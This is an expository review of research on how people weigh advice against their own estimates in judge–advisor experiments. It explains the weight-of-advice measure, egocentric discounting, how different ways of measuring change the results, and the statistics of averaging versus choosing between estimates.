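# How people weigh advice against their own judgement: averaging, egocentric discounting and trust

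## What a judge–advisor experiment is

Research on advice taking deals with how people change a judgement after learning what someone else thinks. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of laboratory experiment, the judge–advisor system. A participant, called the judge, estimates some quantity. The experimenter then shows the judge an estimate from an advisor, who may be a person, a group or a machine, and the judge can revise or keep their own estimate.

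The main result of such an experiment is the weight of advice, which is how far judges move towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their own first estimate. On average people move about 30 per cent of the way. Moving halfway would be better if the advisor is as accurate as the judge, and psychologists have spent some three decades studying why people move less than that. Researchers who study how people work with machines use the weight of advice as a measure of trust, and formal models in which agents learn from one another include a parameter with a similar role.

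### The three steps of a trial

In a judge–advisor experiment, a participant, called the judge, might see a photograph of a jar of coins and estimate that it holds 150. This is the initial estimate. Later the judge sees the photograph again, along with the initial estimate and a second figure, 163, which is the advice. The judge then enters a revised estimate, 155, and the trial ends. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) use these three numbers to illustrate the method in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, participants judged twelve jars holding between 36 and 273 coins, first alone and then with advice.

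*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a version that many later experiments resemble. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events from the past 300 years, giving with each answer a low and a high bound that they were meant to be 95 per cent sure contained the true date. They learned that there would be a second round only after the last question. In that round, the computer showed each question again with the student's own answer and the answer of an advisor identified by a letter. In Yaniv's sample trial, the question is when the Suez Canal opened, the judge has answered 1905, and "advisor K" has answered 1830. The letter changed with every question, because the computer drew each piece of advice at random from a pool of fifty answers by earlier participants. Nobody told the judges the correct dates, so they had almost no information about how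 good the advice was. They did have a reason to use it well, because each final estimate with an above-average accuracy score earned a bonus of one shekel, then about 30 US cents.

Other designs give judges feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, saw a bot's recommendation, answered again and then saw the true proportion. Over many trials, judges can learn how accurate they and the bot are. Some experiments skip the initial estimate, as Chang (2014) points out in *Is It Best to Have It All*, a thesis on conflicting expert advice. These can show that advice influences people, but without an initial estimate, researchers can't measure how far the advice moved someone.

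### The weight of advice

The formula compares the distance the judge moved with the distance the judge could have moved:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the jar this gives (155 − 150) / (163 − 150) = 5/13, or 0.38. The weight would be 0 if the judge had stayed at 150, 0.5 if the judge had moved to the midpoint, 156.5, and 1 if the judge had typed 163. The weight on the judge's own initial estimate is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Some authors report this second weight instead, so readers have to check which of the two a figure refers to.

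Rearranging the formula turns the revised estimate into a weighted average of the other two numbers:

revised estimate = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × initial estimate

155 = 5/13 × 163 + 8/13 × 150

As long as the advice differs from the initial estimate, some weight will satisfy the equation whatever the judge's final answer is, so the weight does not show how the judge reached that answer. The judge may have combined eight parts of one number with five of the other, but could equally have decided to go a bit higher and picked the next round number, or looked at the photograph again and noticed another row of coins.

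Averages over many trials are even less informative on this point. Love and colleagues, building on an observation by the decision researchers Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, describe someone who keeps the initial estimate on 70 per cent of trials and adopts the advice completely on the other 30 per cent. That person's mean weight is 0.3, although none of the answers lies between the two estimates. If this person judged the jar ten times, they would answer 150 seven times and 163 three times, giving a mean of 153.9. A judge who moved three tenths of the way every time would have the same mean, so the two can be distinguished only by looking at individual trials.

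### Error, variance and precision

Whether a weight of 0.38 is too low or too high depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are. The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the estimate of Yaniv's sample judge was 36 years too late and advisor K's was 39 years too early. Yaniv treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and random error. Bias stays the same from one estimate to the next. For example, a person who always forgets the coins hidden in the middle of the jar will undercount every time. Random error varies, pushing estimates up for one jar and down for another.

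Variance measures how widely errors scatter. It is the average of the squared differences between each error and the average error. If a judge's errors on four jars are +10, −10, +10 and −10 coins, the average error is 0 and the variance is 100. An advisor with errors of +20, −20, +20 and −20 has a variance of 400. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is 0.01 for the judge and 0.0025 for the advisor. The judge's errors are half as large as the advisor's, which makes the judge four times as precise.

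Precision is a good guide to accuracy only where bias is small. Someone who undercounts every jar by exactly 30 coins has zero variance, and so unlimited precision, but is wrong every time. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) work out mathematically how a judge should combine two estimates. They avoid the problem of bias by assuming that both people's estimates scatter around the true value. They also assume that the two people's errors are independent.

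Error correlation expresses how far the judge's errors and the advisor's go in the same direction. It runs from 1, where the two always err together and in proportion, through 0, where one person's error is no guide to the other's, down to −1, where they err in opposite directions. Two students who learned the same wrong date from the same textbook have correlated errors, and the second student's opinion adds little to the first's. In the Suez example the errors happened to be opposite, and the midpoint of the two answers lands within two years of the truth. A single trial cannot establish a correlation, though, since that takes many pairs of estimates. Correlated errors can also mislead a judge who consults several people. Advisors whose errors depend on one another are usually less accurate than independent advisors, and yet they agree with each other more, as Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues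 (2021) note in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*

Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy, relative to one's own judgement, warrants. Under Bednarik and Schultze's assumptions, each estimate should be weighted in proportion to its precision. If judge and advisor are equally precise, the advice should get a weight of 0.5, so the judge who gave it 0.38 was discounting. If the judge is four times as precise, as in the example above, the advice should get 0.2, so 0.38 is too much.

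Experimenters seldom know how precise each individual is, so many take judges and advisors from the same population. In Yaniv's experiment the judges' initial answers were off by 56 years on average and the advisors' by 50, so a typical judge had no reason to favour their own answer. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, use the term more loosely than its definition, for people who weigh their own estimate more heavily than other people's. Doing so is a mistake only when the other estimates are at least about as good. Yaniv also calls the tendency the self/other effect, and Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, prefer "conservatism".

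### Where the design came from

Tzioti, in *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, identifies Brehmer and Hagafors (1986) as the first paper on advice taking. Until then, decision research had mostly studied individuals who decide alone, and research on small groups had studied members who share responsibility for a joint decision. At work, however, one person often consults others and then decides. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) studied this arrangement in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, and later researchers cite them for the judge–advisor system. They used a choice task, in which the judge picks one of several options. Apart from asking how confident the judge is, a researcher can only record whether the choice matches the recommendation.

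Numerical estimates allow finer measurement. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then withdrew feedback and offered them advice from people with more or less experience. Participants shifted about 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards the advisor's estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, based their account on egocentric discounting and on the reputation that advisors gain and lose with the judge. Three of their studies measured how judges weighted advice, and a fourth measured how much judges would pay for it.

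The literature has grown a good deal since. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 empirical articles from 2006 to 2020, about four in five of which used laboratory experiments. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues includes only experiments that report the weight of advice or a close variant, and covers 129 independent datasets and 17,296 participants.

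### What the judges estimate, and what counts as advice

Judges can be asked to estimate almost any quantity. They have priced backpacks from a list of features, guessed the average salaries of business-school graduates and estimated people's weight from photographs. Trouche and colleagues asked for life expectancy in eight countries. Other tasks have no correct answer. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants judged the age of each face in one block of trials and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 100 in another. A researcher can compute the weight given to advice in both blocks. But trustworthiness ratings have no true value, so error and precision lose their usual meaning, and there is no standard for saying that a judge discounted the advice.

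In ordinary life, advice can be a recommendation with reasons, a warning, extra facts, help with how to decide, or just encouragement. In most of these experiments, it is only another person's estimate. Trouche and colleagues note that the people who produced the estimates did not mean them as advice, and that experimenters generally present them as other people's opinions. Some experimenters do not use the word "advice" at all. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* left it out of the instructions and told participants that they would see randomly drawn estimates from an earlier study, although the experimenters had fixed the figures beforehand.

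Often, then, there is no real advisor, and the experimenter decides how good the advice is. Yaniv's pool of fifty answers kept the natural spread of students' guesses. In a later experiment in the same paper, the computer added or subtracted a set number of years from each judge's own estimate, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Advice from the pool had cut judges' average error from 56 years to 45, whereas the artificial advice cut it only from 66 to 63. On most questions, Trouche and colleagues used the correct life expectancy as the advice and told judges that it came from another participant. Moving 30 per cent of the way towards the advice is sensible in one of these experiments and wastes good information in another, and judges have little means of knowing which experiment they are in.

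In the typical laboratory study that Kämmer and colleagues describe, the judge works alone, has no say in whether advice is given, decides within minutes and has no past or future relationship with the advisor. Often the only stake is a small payment for accuracy. Field research in organisations looks at managers who seek out advisors they know, for decisions that can take months and damage their status or reputation. Laboratory studies leave out most of these features so that researchers can change one thing at a time and measure how it affects the weight the judge gives the advice.

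*Advice taking and decision-making*, a review of the field by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), sorts the things that researchers vary and measure into inputs, process and outputs. In Bailey and colleagues' account of the scheme, the inputs include the judge's initial opinion and confidence, what the judge knows about the advisor, the number of advisors, whether the advice is optional, the kind of task and any reward for accuracy. Process is the contact between judge and advisor, which ranges from meeting in person to complete anonymity. The outputs are the weight of advice and the judge's accuracy and confidence afterwards. In the jar trial, the only contact is the number 163 appearing on a screen. Most studies allow similarly little contact, so Bailey and colleagues left process out of their analysis. This is a real gap, because contact seems to matter. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments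 in which judges held on to their own opinions less when they could exchange arguments with advisors.

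## How the weight of advice is calculated and where the calculation fails

The weight of advice is a fraction, and most of its defects come from the denominator, which is the advice distance, or the gap between the judge's initial estimate and the advice. The fraction is stable when the gap is wide, becomes erratic as it narrows, and is undefined when it is zero. Researchers handle this in several ways, and their choice can determine whether the same group of people appears to use too little advice or plenty.

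### Advice that matches the initial estimate

If the judge's first estimate and the advice are both 150 coins, the formula divides by zero. Keeping the estimate and adopting the advice would give the same answer, so researchers drop the trial. This loses little data. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, left out 2.33 per cent of answers for this reason, and *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* left out 2.6 per cent of the age trials and 1.0 per cent of the trustworthiness trials.

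The dropped trials are not always a random sample, though. Trouche and colleagues dropped sixteen (2 per cent) because the judge's first estimate matched the advice. The advice in their study was the correct answer, so these were the trials in which the judge had been exactly right the first time.

### Small distances

Suppose a judge means to move some share of the way and misses by a small amount, because of a slip of the hand or a liking for round numbers. The measured weight is then:

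measured weight = intended weight + slip / advice distance

When the advice is 2 units from the judge's first estimate, a one-unit slip in the final estimate changes the weight by 0.5, compared with 0.02 when the advice is 50 units away. A judge who first estimates 150 coins and is advised 152 can't express a weight of 0.3 in whole numbers, because final estimates of 150, 151 and 152 give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

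In a study by Love and colleagues, participants answered by moving a slider, and 26 per cent of the weights fell below 0 or above 1. The researchers blame the imprecision of the computer mouse. When the bot was accurate, its recommendations tended to be close to the participant's answer, and 14.3 per cent of weights were above 1. When its recommendations were further from the truth, 6.9 per cent were. In an earlier study by Soll and Larrick, only 4.6 per cent of weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Participants in advice studies normally type their answers, which avoids mouse errors.

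One remedy is to exclude trials in which the advice is too close to the initial judgement. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people on a university course to forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They excluded rounds in which the advice was less than 5 units from the initial forecast. Trying other cut-offs between 0 and 10 barely changed the mean weights, because few of the distances were that short. On a task where advice is often close, a cut-off would remove many more trials, and judges may well treat close advice differently from distant advice.

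### Weights below 0 and above 1

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes two ways a weight can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The judge can move away from the advice or move past it. If the initial estimate is 150 coins and the advice is 163, a revised estimate of 145 gives a weight of −0.38, and one of 170 gives a weight of 1.54.

Researchers usually set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which they call truncating or winsorizing. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) do this in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* and note that such values occur in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. That rarity is a fair defence of truncating, but the slider experiment shows that such values aren't always so rare.

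Truncating negative weights to 0 hides movement away from the advice, because a judge who distrusts an advisor enough to move the other way gets the same weight as a judge who ignores the advice. It also raises the mean: if someone's weights on two trials are −0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.1, but after truncation it is 0.3.

Truncation also biases the mean when judges are merely imprecise. If a judge ignores all advice but slips produce weights of −0.2 and 0.2 equally often, the true mean is 0 but the truncated mean is 0.1, because truncation raises the −0.2 to 0 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged. For a judge who always adopts the advice, with slips of the same size, the truncated mean is 0.9. A judge who goes halfway stays within the limits, so the mean remains 0.5. Truncation therefore pulls mean weights towards the middle, and an experimenter comparing a trusted advisor with a distrusted one will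 find a smaller difference than there really is. Love and colleagues add that truncation created peaks at 0 and 1 in their data. In the forecasting experiment, where distances were mostly long, it changed the means by 0.02 at most.

Other researchers delete extreme values. The face study removed trials with weights below −1.3 or above 1.3, then moved the remaining outliers to three standard deviations from the mean. These limits are odd because they are symmetrical around 0, while ordinary weights lie between 0 and 1. They keep a trial in which the judge moves away from the advice by 1.2 times the distance between the initial estimate and the advice, but exclude one in which the judge overshoots the advice by 0.4 times that distance.

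A third variant takes absolute values of both the movement and the distance. In the example in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, the judge first estimates the flight from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km, for a weight of 0.5. But a judge who went down to 350 km would also score 0.5, so moving away from the advice scores the same as moving towards it. Trouche and colleagues also used absolute values, but avoided this problem by dropping the 3 per cent of answers that did not lie between the initial estimate and the advice. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues includes such variants, so its pooled weights mix several ways of scoring.

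### A slope instead of an average

Love and colleagues suggest measuring advice taking without division. The researcher plots each trial's shift (revised estimate minus initial estimate) against the advice distance, keeping the signs, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the weight, so a judge who always moves 30 per cent of the way to the advice has a slope of 0.3. Trials with zero distance need no special treatment, and weights outside the range can stay in.

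The slope is closely related to the ordinary mean. Call the distance on a trial d, the shift s and the weight w, so that s = w × d. The best-fitting slope is the number b that makes the sum of the squared misses, (s − b × d)², as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

b = sum of (d × s) / sum of d²

Replacing s with w × d turns this into:

b = sum of (d² × w) / sum of d²

The slope is an average of the individual weights in which each trial counts in proportion to its squared distance. If one trial has distance 5 and weight 0.6 and another has distance 50 and weight 0.2, the plain mean of the weights is 0.40. The slope is (25 × 0.6 + 2,500 × 0.2) / 2,525, or 0.20, because the second trial has 99 per cent of the influence.

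If a judge's random errors are about equally large at all distances, the variance of a trial's weight is proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance between the advice and the judge's first estimate. Counting each trial in proportion to d², as the slope does, is then the most precise way to average, provided that the judge has one constant weight. If judges give near and far advice different weights, there is no single weight to recover. The plain mean then describes what they do on a typical trial, while the slope mostly describes what they do when the advice is far from their own estimate.

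Liu and Sinchaisri calculated both from the same rounds. Participants saw advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the experimenters had fixed all the figures beforehand.

| Source of advice | Mean weight | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

People gave advice less than half the weight when measured by the mean, but more than half when measured by the slope. The city's system ranked last on the mean and first on the slope. The slopes can exceed the means only if forecasts further from the advice moved a larger share of the way towards it. Perhaps individuals moved a larger share when they saw a big gap, or perhaps the people whose forecasts were furthest from the advice were also the most willing to change them. The rankings are unreliable,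 since there were only two rounds per person for each source and the 95 per cent intervals around the slopes overlap heavily. All three intervals also include 0.5. Still, the difference between the columns shows why a mean weight from one paper should not be compared with a slope from another.

Slopes can also fail, because a single extreme trial can dominate them. If the judge of the coin jar types 15 instead of 150, hears 163 and answers 155, the weight of advice comes out at 0.95, and the trial counts about 130 times as much toward the slope as it would have without the typing error. Such errors do occur. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* excluded five of 24,927 age estimates, including 4 and 569.

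### Mixed-effects weights

A slope for each person needs many trials, and most judge–advisor experiments have few. Pooling everybody into one slope solves that problem but mixes differences between people with differences between trials. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2023), in *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds by Process-Consistent Modeling*, propose a compromise, which they call mixed-effects regression weights of advice. The model has two lines:

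revised estimate = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × initial estimate + error

weight = average weight + deviation of this judge + deviation of this question + effects of the conditions

The first line is the weighted average from the definition, plus an error term in the units of the estimate, such as coins or kilometres. The second lets the weight vary by judge, question and experimental condition, such as whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm. One judge may give advice less weight than average, and one question may lead everyone to rely more on the advisor. The model treats the judges' deviations as draws from a common distribution, so a judge with three noisy trials gets an estimate close to the average, while a judge with a hundred consistent trials gets one close to the slope fitted to their own trials.

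These individual differences appear to be fairly stable. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß used data from three published experiments with 344 participants to compare advice taking with the related effects of anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, and hindsight bias, in which knowing the right answer distorts people's memory of their own earlier answer. Individual scores were highly reliable for advice taking, moderately reliable for hindsight bias and not reliable for anchoring.

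Regression can also handle several advisors at once, which the ratio cannot. If a judge at 150 coins sees 140, 163 and 180 and answers 158, there is one movement to divide among three distances, and many combinations of weights would fit. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* showed the advice one piece at a time and asked for a new estimate after each, so that every step had its own ratio. Regression instead estimates a weight for each advisor, and the weight on the judge's own estimate is 1 minus their sum. When Rebholz, Biella and Hütter applied this to an experiment in which judges saw three pieces of advice at once, they found no evidence that judges weighted the three differently. In the rounds where Liu and Sinchaisri showed the advice of both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.35 for the participant's initial forecast, 0.37 for the city's system and 0.28 for the personal assistant.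 The method works only if the advisors disagree in varying ways. If two advisors always give the same figure, regression cannot separate their weights.

### What every version leaves out

All these measures track how far a single estimate moves, but advice can affect a judge without moving it. In the first experiment by Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 27 students estimated 60 flight distances between European capitals and rated their confidence before and after receiving advice. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by between 5 and 75 per cent. When the advice was closest to their own estimates, students kept those estimates about 80 per cent of the time, which gives a weight of 0, yet their confidence also rose most because they had used the advice as confirmation. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure that captures such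 changes, called the influence of advice. It compares the probabilities that people assign to all possible answers before and after the advice, instead of only their best guesses. For example, a judge who thinks a jar holds 150 coins, give or take 50, and whose advisor also says 150, might end up at 150, give or take 20. The weight of advice is undefined for that trial, even though the judge has become more certain.

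Advice on some questions may also improve the initial estimates that judges make on later ones. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) tested this in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated ten flight distances between European capitals without advice and then twenty more. For those twenty, one group got advice from the same earlier participant each time, another from a different participant each time, and a third got none. In the second experiment, 132 students estimated the weight of objects such as a hammer or an umbrella without touching them. Three groups were advised by the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants and knew which, and a fourth group had no advisor. In the third experiment, 160 students estimated flight distances, with the best and the worst of 76 earlier participants as advisors.

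Accuracy is measured as the average error, as a percentage of the true value. The gain from advice can be split into two parts. One is already present in the initial estimates, before the judge has seen any advice on that question, and the researchers attribute it to learning. The other comes from moving towards the advice.

| Experiment and advisor | Error without advice | Initial estimates after earlier advice | Revised estimates | Share of gain from learning |
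|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary participants | 71% | 47% | 43% | 83% |
| 2, best advisor | 201% | 84% | 62% | 84% |
| 2, middle advisor | 201% | 120% | 115% | 94% |
| 3, best advisor | 58% | 34% | 26% | about three quarters |

The worst advisors did not improve anyone's estimates, but they did no significant harm either. In the third experiment, telling students how their advisor had ranked did not significantly affect how much they learned.

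The researchers think that judges mostly learn the right scale. Someone who keeps guessing twice as high as the advisor starts guessing lower. Once a judge has adjusted, the next initial estimate is close to the advice, so the judge has little reason to move. If the judge doesn't move, the weight of advice is 0, even though the initial estimate already reflects most of the benefit of the advice. The distance between the initial estimate and the advice also shrinks as the experiment goes on, which makes the later ratios noisier.

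These students had a lot to learn, however, since their errors without advice averaged between 58 and 201 per cent. A few very poor guessers also raised the average. In the first experiment, the worst judge was off by 458 per cent and the worst advisor by 146 per cent. The third experiment had no group without advice, so its baseline is the students' own practice trials. Schultze and colleagues expect learning to matter less when judge and advisor already understand the task about equally well. Most of the gain would then come from combining the two estimates.

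## How much weight advice deserves

Combining two estimates helps because some of their errors cancel. The weight that cancels the most error can be calculated from the size of the judge's errors, the size of the advisor's errors, and the correlation between them. Judges almost never know these quantities, so researchers have also asked which strategies work well when the judge has only a rough idea of who is more accurate.

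### The best weight

Call the judge's typical error σJ and the advisor's σA. Each is the square root of that person's variance. Call the error correlation ρ, and assume that neither person is biased. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the true value drops out of the weighted average and leaves only the errors:

error of revised estimate = w × advisor's error + (1 − w) × judge's error

Squaring this and averaging over many trials gives the expected squared error, which for unbiased estimates is the same as the variance:

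expected squared error = w²σA² + (1 − w)²σJ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσJσA

The first term grows as the judge leans on the advisor, and the second grows as the judge leans on the initial estimate. To find the lowest point, take the derivative with respect to w, set it to zero and solve:

w = (σJ² − ρσJσA) / (σJ² + σA² − 2ρσJσA)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the weight on advice simplifies to σJ² / (σJ² + σA²), so each estimate counts in proportion to its precision. Bednarik and Schultze derive the same weighting differently, by assuming normally distributed errors and finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. A Bayesian with no other information would combine the estimates the same way.

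If judge and advisor are equally accurate, both have a typical error of σ, and the formula becomes σ²(1 − ρ) / [2σ²(1 − ρ)], which is 0.5 for any correlation below 1. The correlation does affect how much the advice helps, since the variance at the midpoint is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With typical errors of 10 coins, the judge's variance falls from 100 to 50 if the errors are independent, but only to 75 if they correlate at 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the advice duplicates the judge's own estimate, so any weight gives the same answer.

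Correlation does change the best weight when one person is more accurate. Suppose the advisor has seen the judge's estimate and repeats it with random errors added, so that the judge's typical error is 10 and the advisor's is 20. Their errors then correlate at 0.5, and the formula gives a weight of 0, because the advice is only the judge's own estimate plus noise. If the judge is instead the one repeating the advisor's estimate with errors, the best weight is 1. Stronger correlations push the best weight outside the range from 0 to 1. An advisor who always errs in the same direction as the judge, and exactly twice as far, deserves a weight of −1. The judge will reach the truth by moving away from the advice by the full distance between the two estimates. Real judges can hardly know enough to do this, but a negative weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

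### What a wrong weight costs

The table compares three weights for a judge whose typical error is 10 coins, so the variance without advice is 100. The errors are independent.

| Advisor's typical error | Best weight | Variance at best weight | Variance at 0.3 | Variance at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 51 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 85 | 125 |

Discounting advice does the most harm when the advisor is good. Judges who move 30 per cent of the way towards an equally good advisor lose very little. They remove 42 of the 50 points of variance that the advice could have removed, so their typical error is 7.6 coins instead of 7.1. If the advisor is twice as accurate as they are, moving 30 per cent of the way leaves a typical error of 7.2 coins when 4.5 was possible.

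The pattern follows from a simple rule:

extra variance = (weight used − best weight)² × average squared advice distance

The extra squared error from a wrong weight grows with the square of the miss, so small misses add little and large ones add much more. A weight that is off by 0.2 adds 0.04 times the average squared distance between the two estimates, and one that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 times. Researchers call this flatness around the best weight the flat maximum. Because of it, Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, treat the plain average as a fair benchmark for all combinations whose weights are not extreme.

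The last row of the table shows that judges can also give advice too much weight. Giving equal weight to an advisor with twice the judge's typical error is worse than ignoring the advice, with a variance of 125 against 100. If the errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of w improves on the initial estimate as long as the advisor's variance is less than (2 − w)/w times the judge's. The limit is 3 times for a weight of 0.5 and 5.7 times for 0.3. Compared with equal weighting, moving 30 per cent of the way towards the advice is less accurate when the advisor is good but less harmful when the advisor is bad.

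### Averaging or choosing

Soll and Larrick's 2009 PAR model compares two strategies that need no calculation of weights. The judge can always take the midpoint of the two estimates, or can decide which person is better and always use that person's estimates. The letters stand for probability, accuracy and redundancy. In Herzog and Hertwig's account, probability is the chance that the judge correctly picks the better set of estimates. Accuracy is the ratio of the larger average error to the smaller, where an error is the absolute distance from the truth. Redundancy is the extent to which the two people make the same mistakes, measured by the bracketing rate, which is the share of questions on which the true value lies between the two estimates.

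Bracketing matters because it decides whether averaging cancels any error. Take a jar of 150 coins. Estimates of 160 and 180 are both too high, by 10 and 30, and their midpoint is too high by 20, exactly the average of the two errors. Estimates of 140 and 180 also miss by 10 and 30, but on opposite sides, and their midpoint misses by only 10. The saving is the size of the smaller error. Over many questions, then, a judge who averages does as well as one who picks by tossing a coin, plus a saving on every bracketed question. A judge who chooses has to beat the coin by enough to make up for those savings. Averaging therefore wins when

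bracketing rate × average smaller error on bracketed questions > (probability of picking the better person − 0.5) × (larger average error − smaller average error)

If one person is off by 10 coins on average and the other by 13, a judge who knows which is more accurate reduces the average error by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 coins compared with choosing at random. A judge who picks the more accurate person 70 per cent of the time reduces it by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 coins. A judge who can do no better than chance gains nothing by choosing, so averaging is more accurate unless the two estimates never bracket the truth.

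Two unbiased people with independent errors bracket the truth, one guessing too high and the other too low, on half of all questions. For normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the rate to a third. With an accuracy ratio of 1.3, as in the example, averaging beats always choosing the more accurate person once the bracketing rate reaches about 35 per cent. A shared bias lowers the rate because judge and advisor then tend to err in the same direction. Choosing then does better relative to averaging, though neither strategy can remove an error that both people make.

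Herzog and Hertwig applied the model to people who advise themselves. They had 285 students at the University of Basel answer twenty general-knowledge questions with percentages, answer them again, and then settle on a final figure. Some students just made a second estimate, while others had to assume that their first answer was wrong and think of reasons why. The two estimates bracketed the truth on 22 per cent of questions among students who had argued with themselves, against 14 per cent among the rest. The accuracy ratios were close to 1.1 in both groups. At those values, students who had just answered twice would have had to identify their better set of answers between 60 and 80 per cent of the time to beat averaging, and students who had argued with themselves could not have beaten it even if they had always identified the better set. On the questions where students did not combine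 their two answers, only 42 per cent of the students were more accurate than their own averages would have been. Two people's errors are usually more independent than those of one person answering twice, so averaging should have a larger advantage with real advisors.

Choosing a single expert is plainly right in some cases. If someone's heart stops in a restaurant, the other diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a poll (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*). Such a large and visible gap in knowledge is rare among people who estimate the same quantity for a living. The paper's other example is a finance director who reads the forecasts of about fifty economists in January 2006 and learns that Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

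### Weighting with a wrong idea of who is better

The PAR model leaves out a third strategy, leaning towards the better estimate without adopting it. In Soll and Larrick's own experiments, judges neither chose one estimate nor averaged the two on more than 30 per cent of trials. Bednarik and Schultze analysed whether those judges were acting sensibly.

A judge who knew the ratio of the two variances exactly would always do at least as well by weighting as by averaging or choosing. That follows from the algebra, since averaging and choosing are just weights of 0.5, 0 and 1. The interesting case is a judge who gets the ratio wrong. Bednarik and Schultze multiply the true ratio by a misperception factor, so the weight becomes

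weight of advice = 1 / (1 + factor × advisor's variance / judge's variance)

A factor of 1 means that the judge sees the ratio correctly. A factor of 3 means that the judge overrates their own precision, relative to the advisor's, threefold. The same judge also uses the distorted ratio when choosing, and so keeps the initial estimate unless the distorted ratio is below 1. Putting a factor of 3 and a judge's variance of 100 into their formulas gives the following variances:

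| Advisor's variance | Weight the judge gives | Weighting | Averaging | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 27 | 31 | 25 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 38 | 35 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 88 | 125 | 100 |

Weighting is never the worst of the three strategies in the table. Averaging is most accurate in the middle rows, where the gap in ability is small compared with the judge's misperception of it. Choosing is most accurate only in the first row, where the advisor is so much better that even this overconfident judge recognises it. When the advisor is slightly less good, with a variance of 40, the judge wrongly concludes that their own estimate is better and ignores the advice. Weighting limits the damage from this error because a judge who is wrong about who is better still gives the better estimate some weight.

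Expected squared error rises with the square of the distance from the best weight, so weighting beats averaging exactly when the judge's weight is closer to the best weight than 0.5 is. The larger the gap in ability, the further the best weight is from 0.5 and the more room the judge has for error. If the judge's typical error is 15 coins and the advisor's is 10, the best weight on the advice is 0.69. A judge who takes the ratio of the advisor's variance to their own to be half or one and a half times its true size will use 0.82 or 0.60, and both beat the midpoint. Once one person's variance is three times the other's, weighting beats averaging for every judge who knows which of the two is better, however badly they exaggerate the difference.

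Bednarik and Schultze also test a judge who averages when the two people seem similarly accurate and chooses one estimate when one person seems much better. A judge who perceives the difference perfectly should switch from averaging to choosing when one variance is three times the other, because at that ratio averaging stops improving on the better person's estimate. A judge who perceives it imperfectly may misjudge the ratio and choose one estimate when averaging would have been better. Weighting the estimates by perceived accuracy beats this mixed strategy over a wide range of ratios and misperceptions.

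That range is an area on a graph, however, and the analysis does not establish how often real judges fall inside it. It also assumes independent errors and no bias, which is when discarding an estimate loses the most information. When errors are strongly correlated, the best weight moves towards the better person, and choosing one estimate becomes more reasonable. The two models also measure error differently, since the PAR model uses plain distances and Bednarik and Schultze use squares. Bednarik and Schultze argue that this cannot change which strategy wins. They are right for unbiased normal errors and a fixed weight, because the average distance from the truth is then always about 0.8 times the square root of the variance. But a judge who sometimes picks the wrong person produces a mixture of small and large errors, and squaring gives more weight to the large ones.

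### The judge who knows more

Many experimenters treat 0.5 as the right weight for advice and anything lower as egocentric discounting. But an individual judge who knows more than the advisor should give the advice less than half the weight. If the judge's typical error is half the advisor's, a weight of 0.5 produces a worse answer than ignoring the advice.

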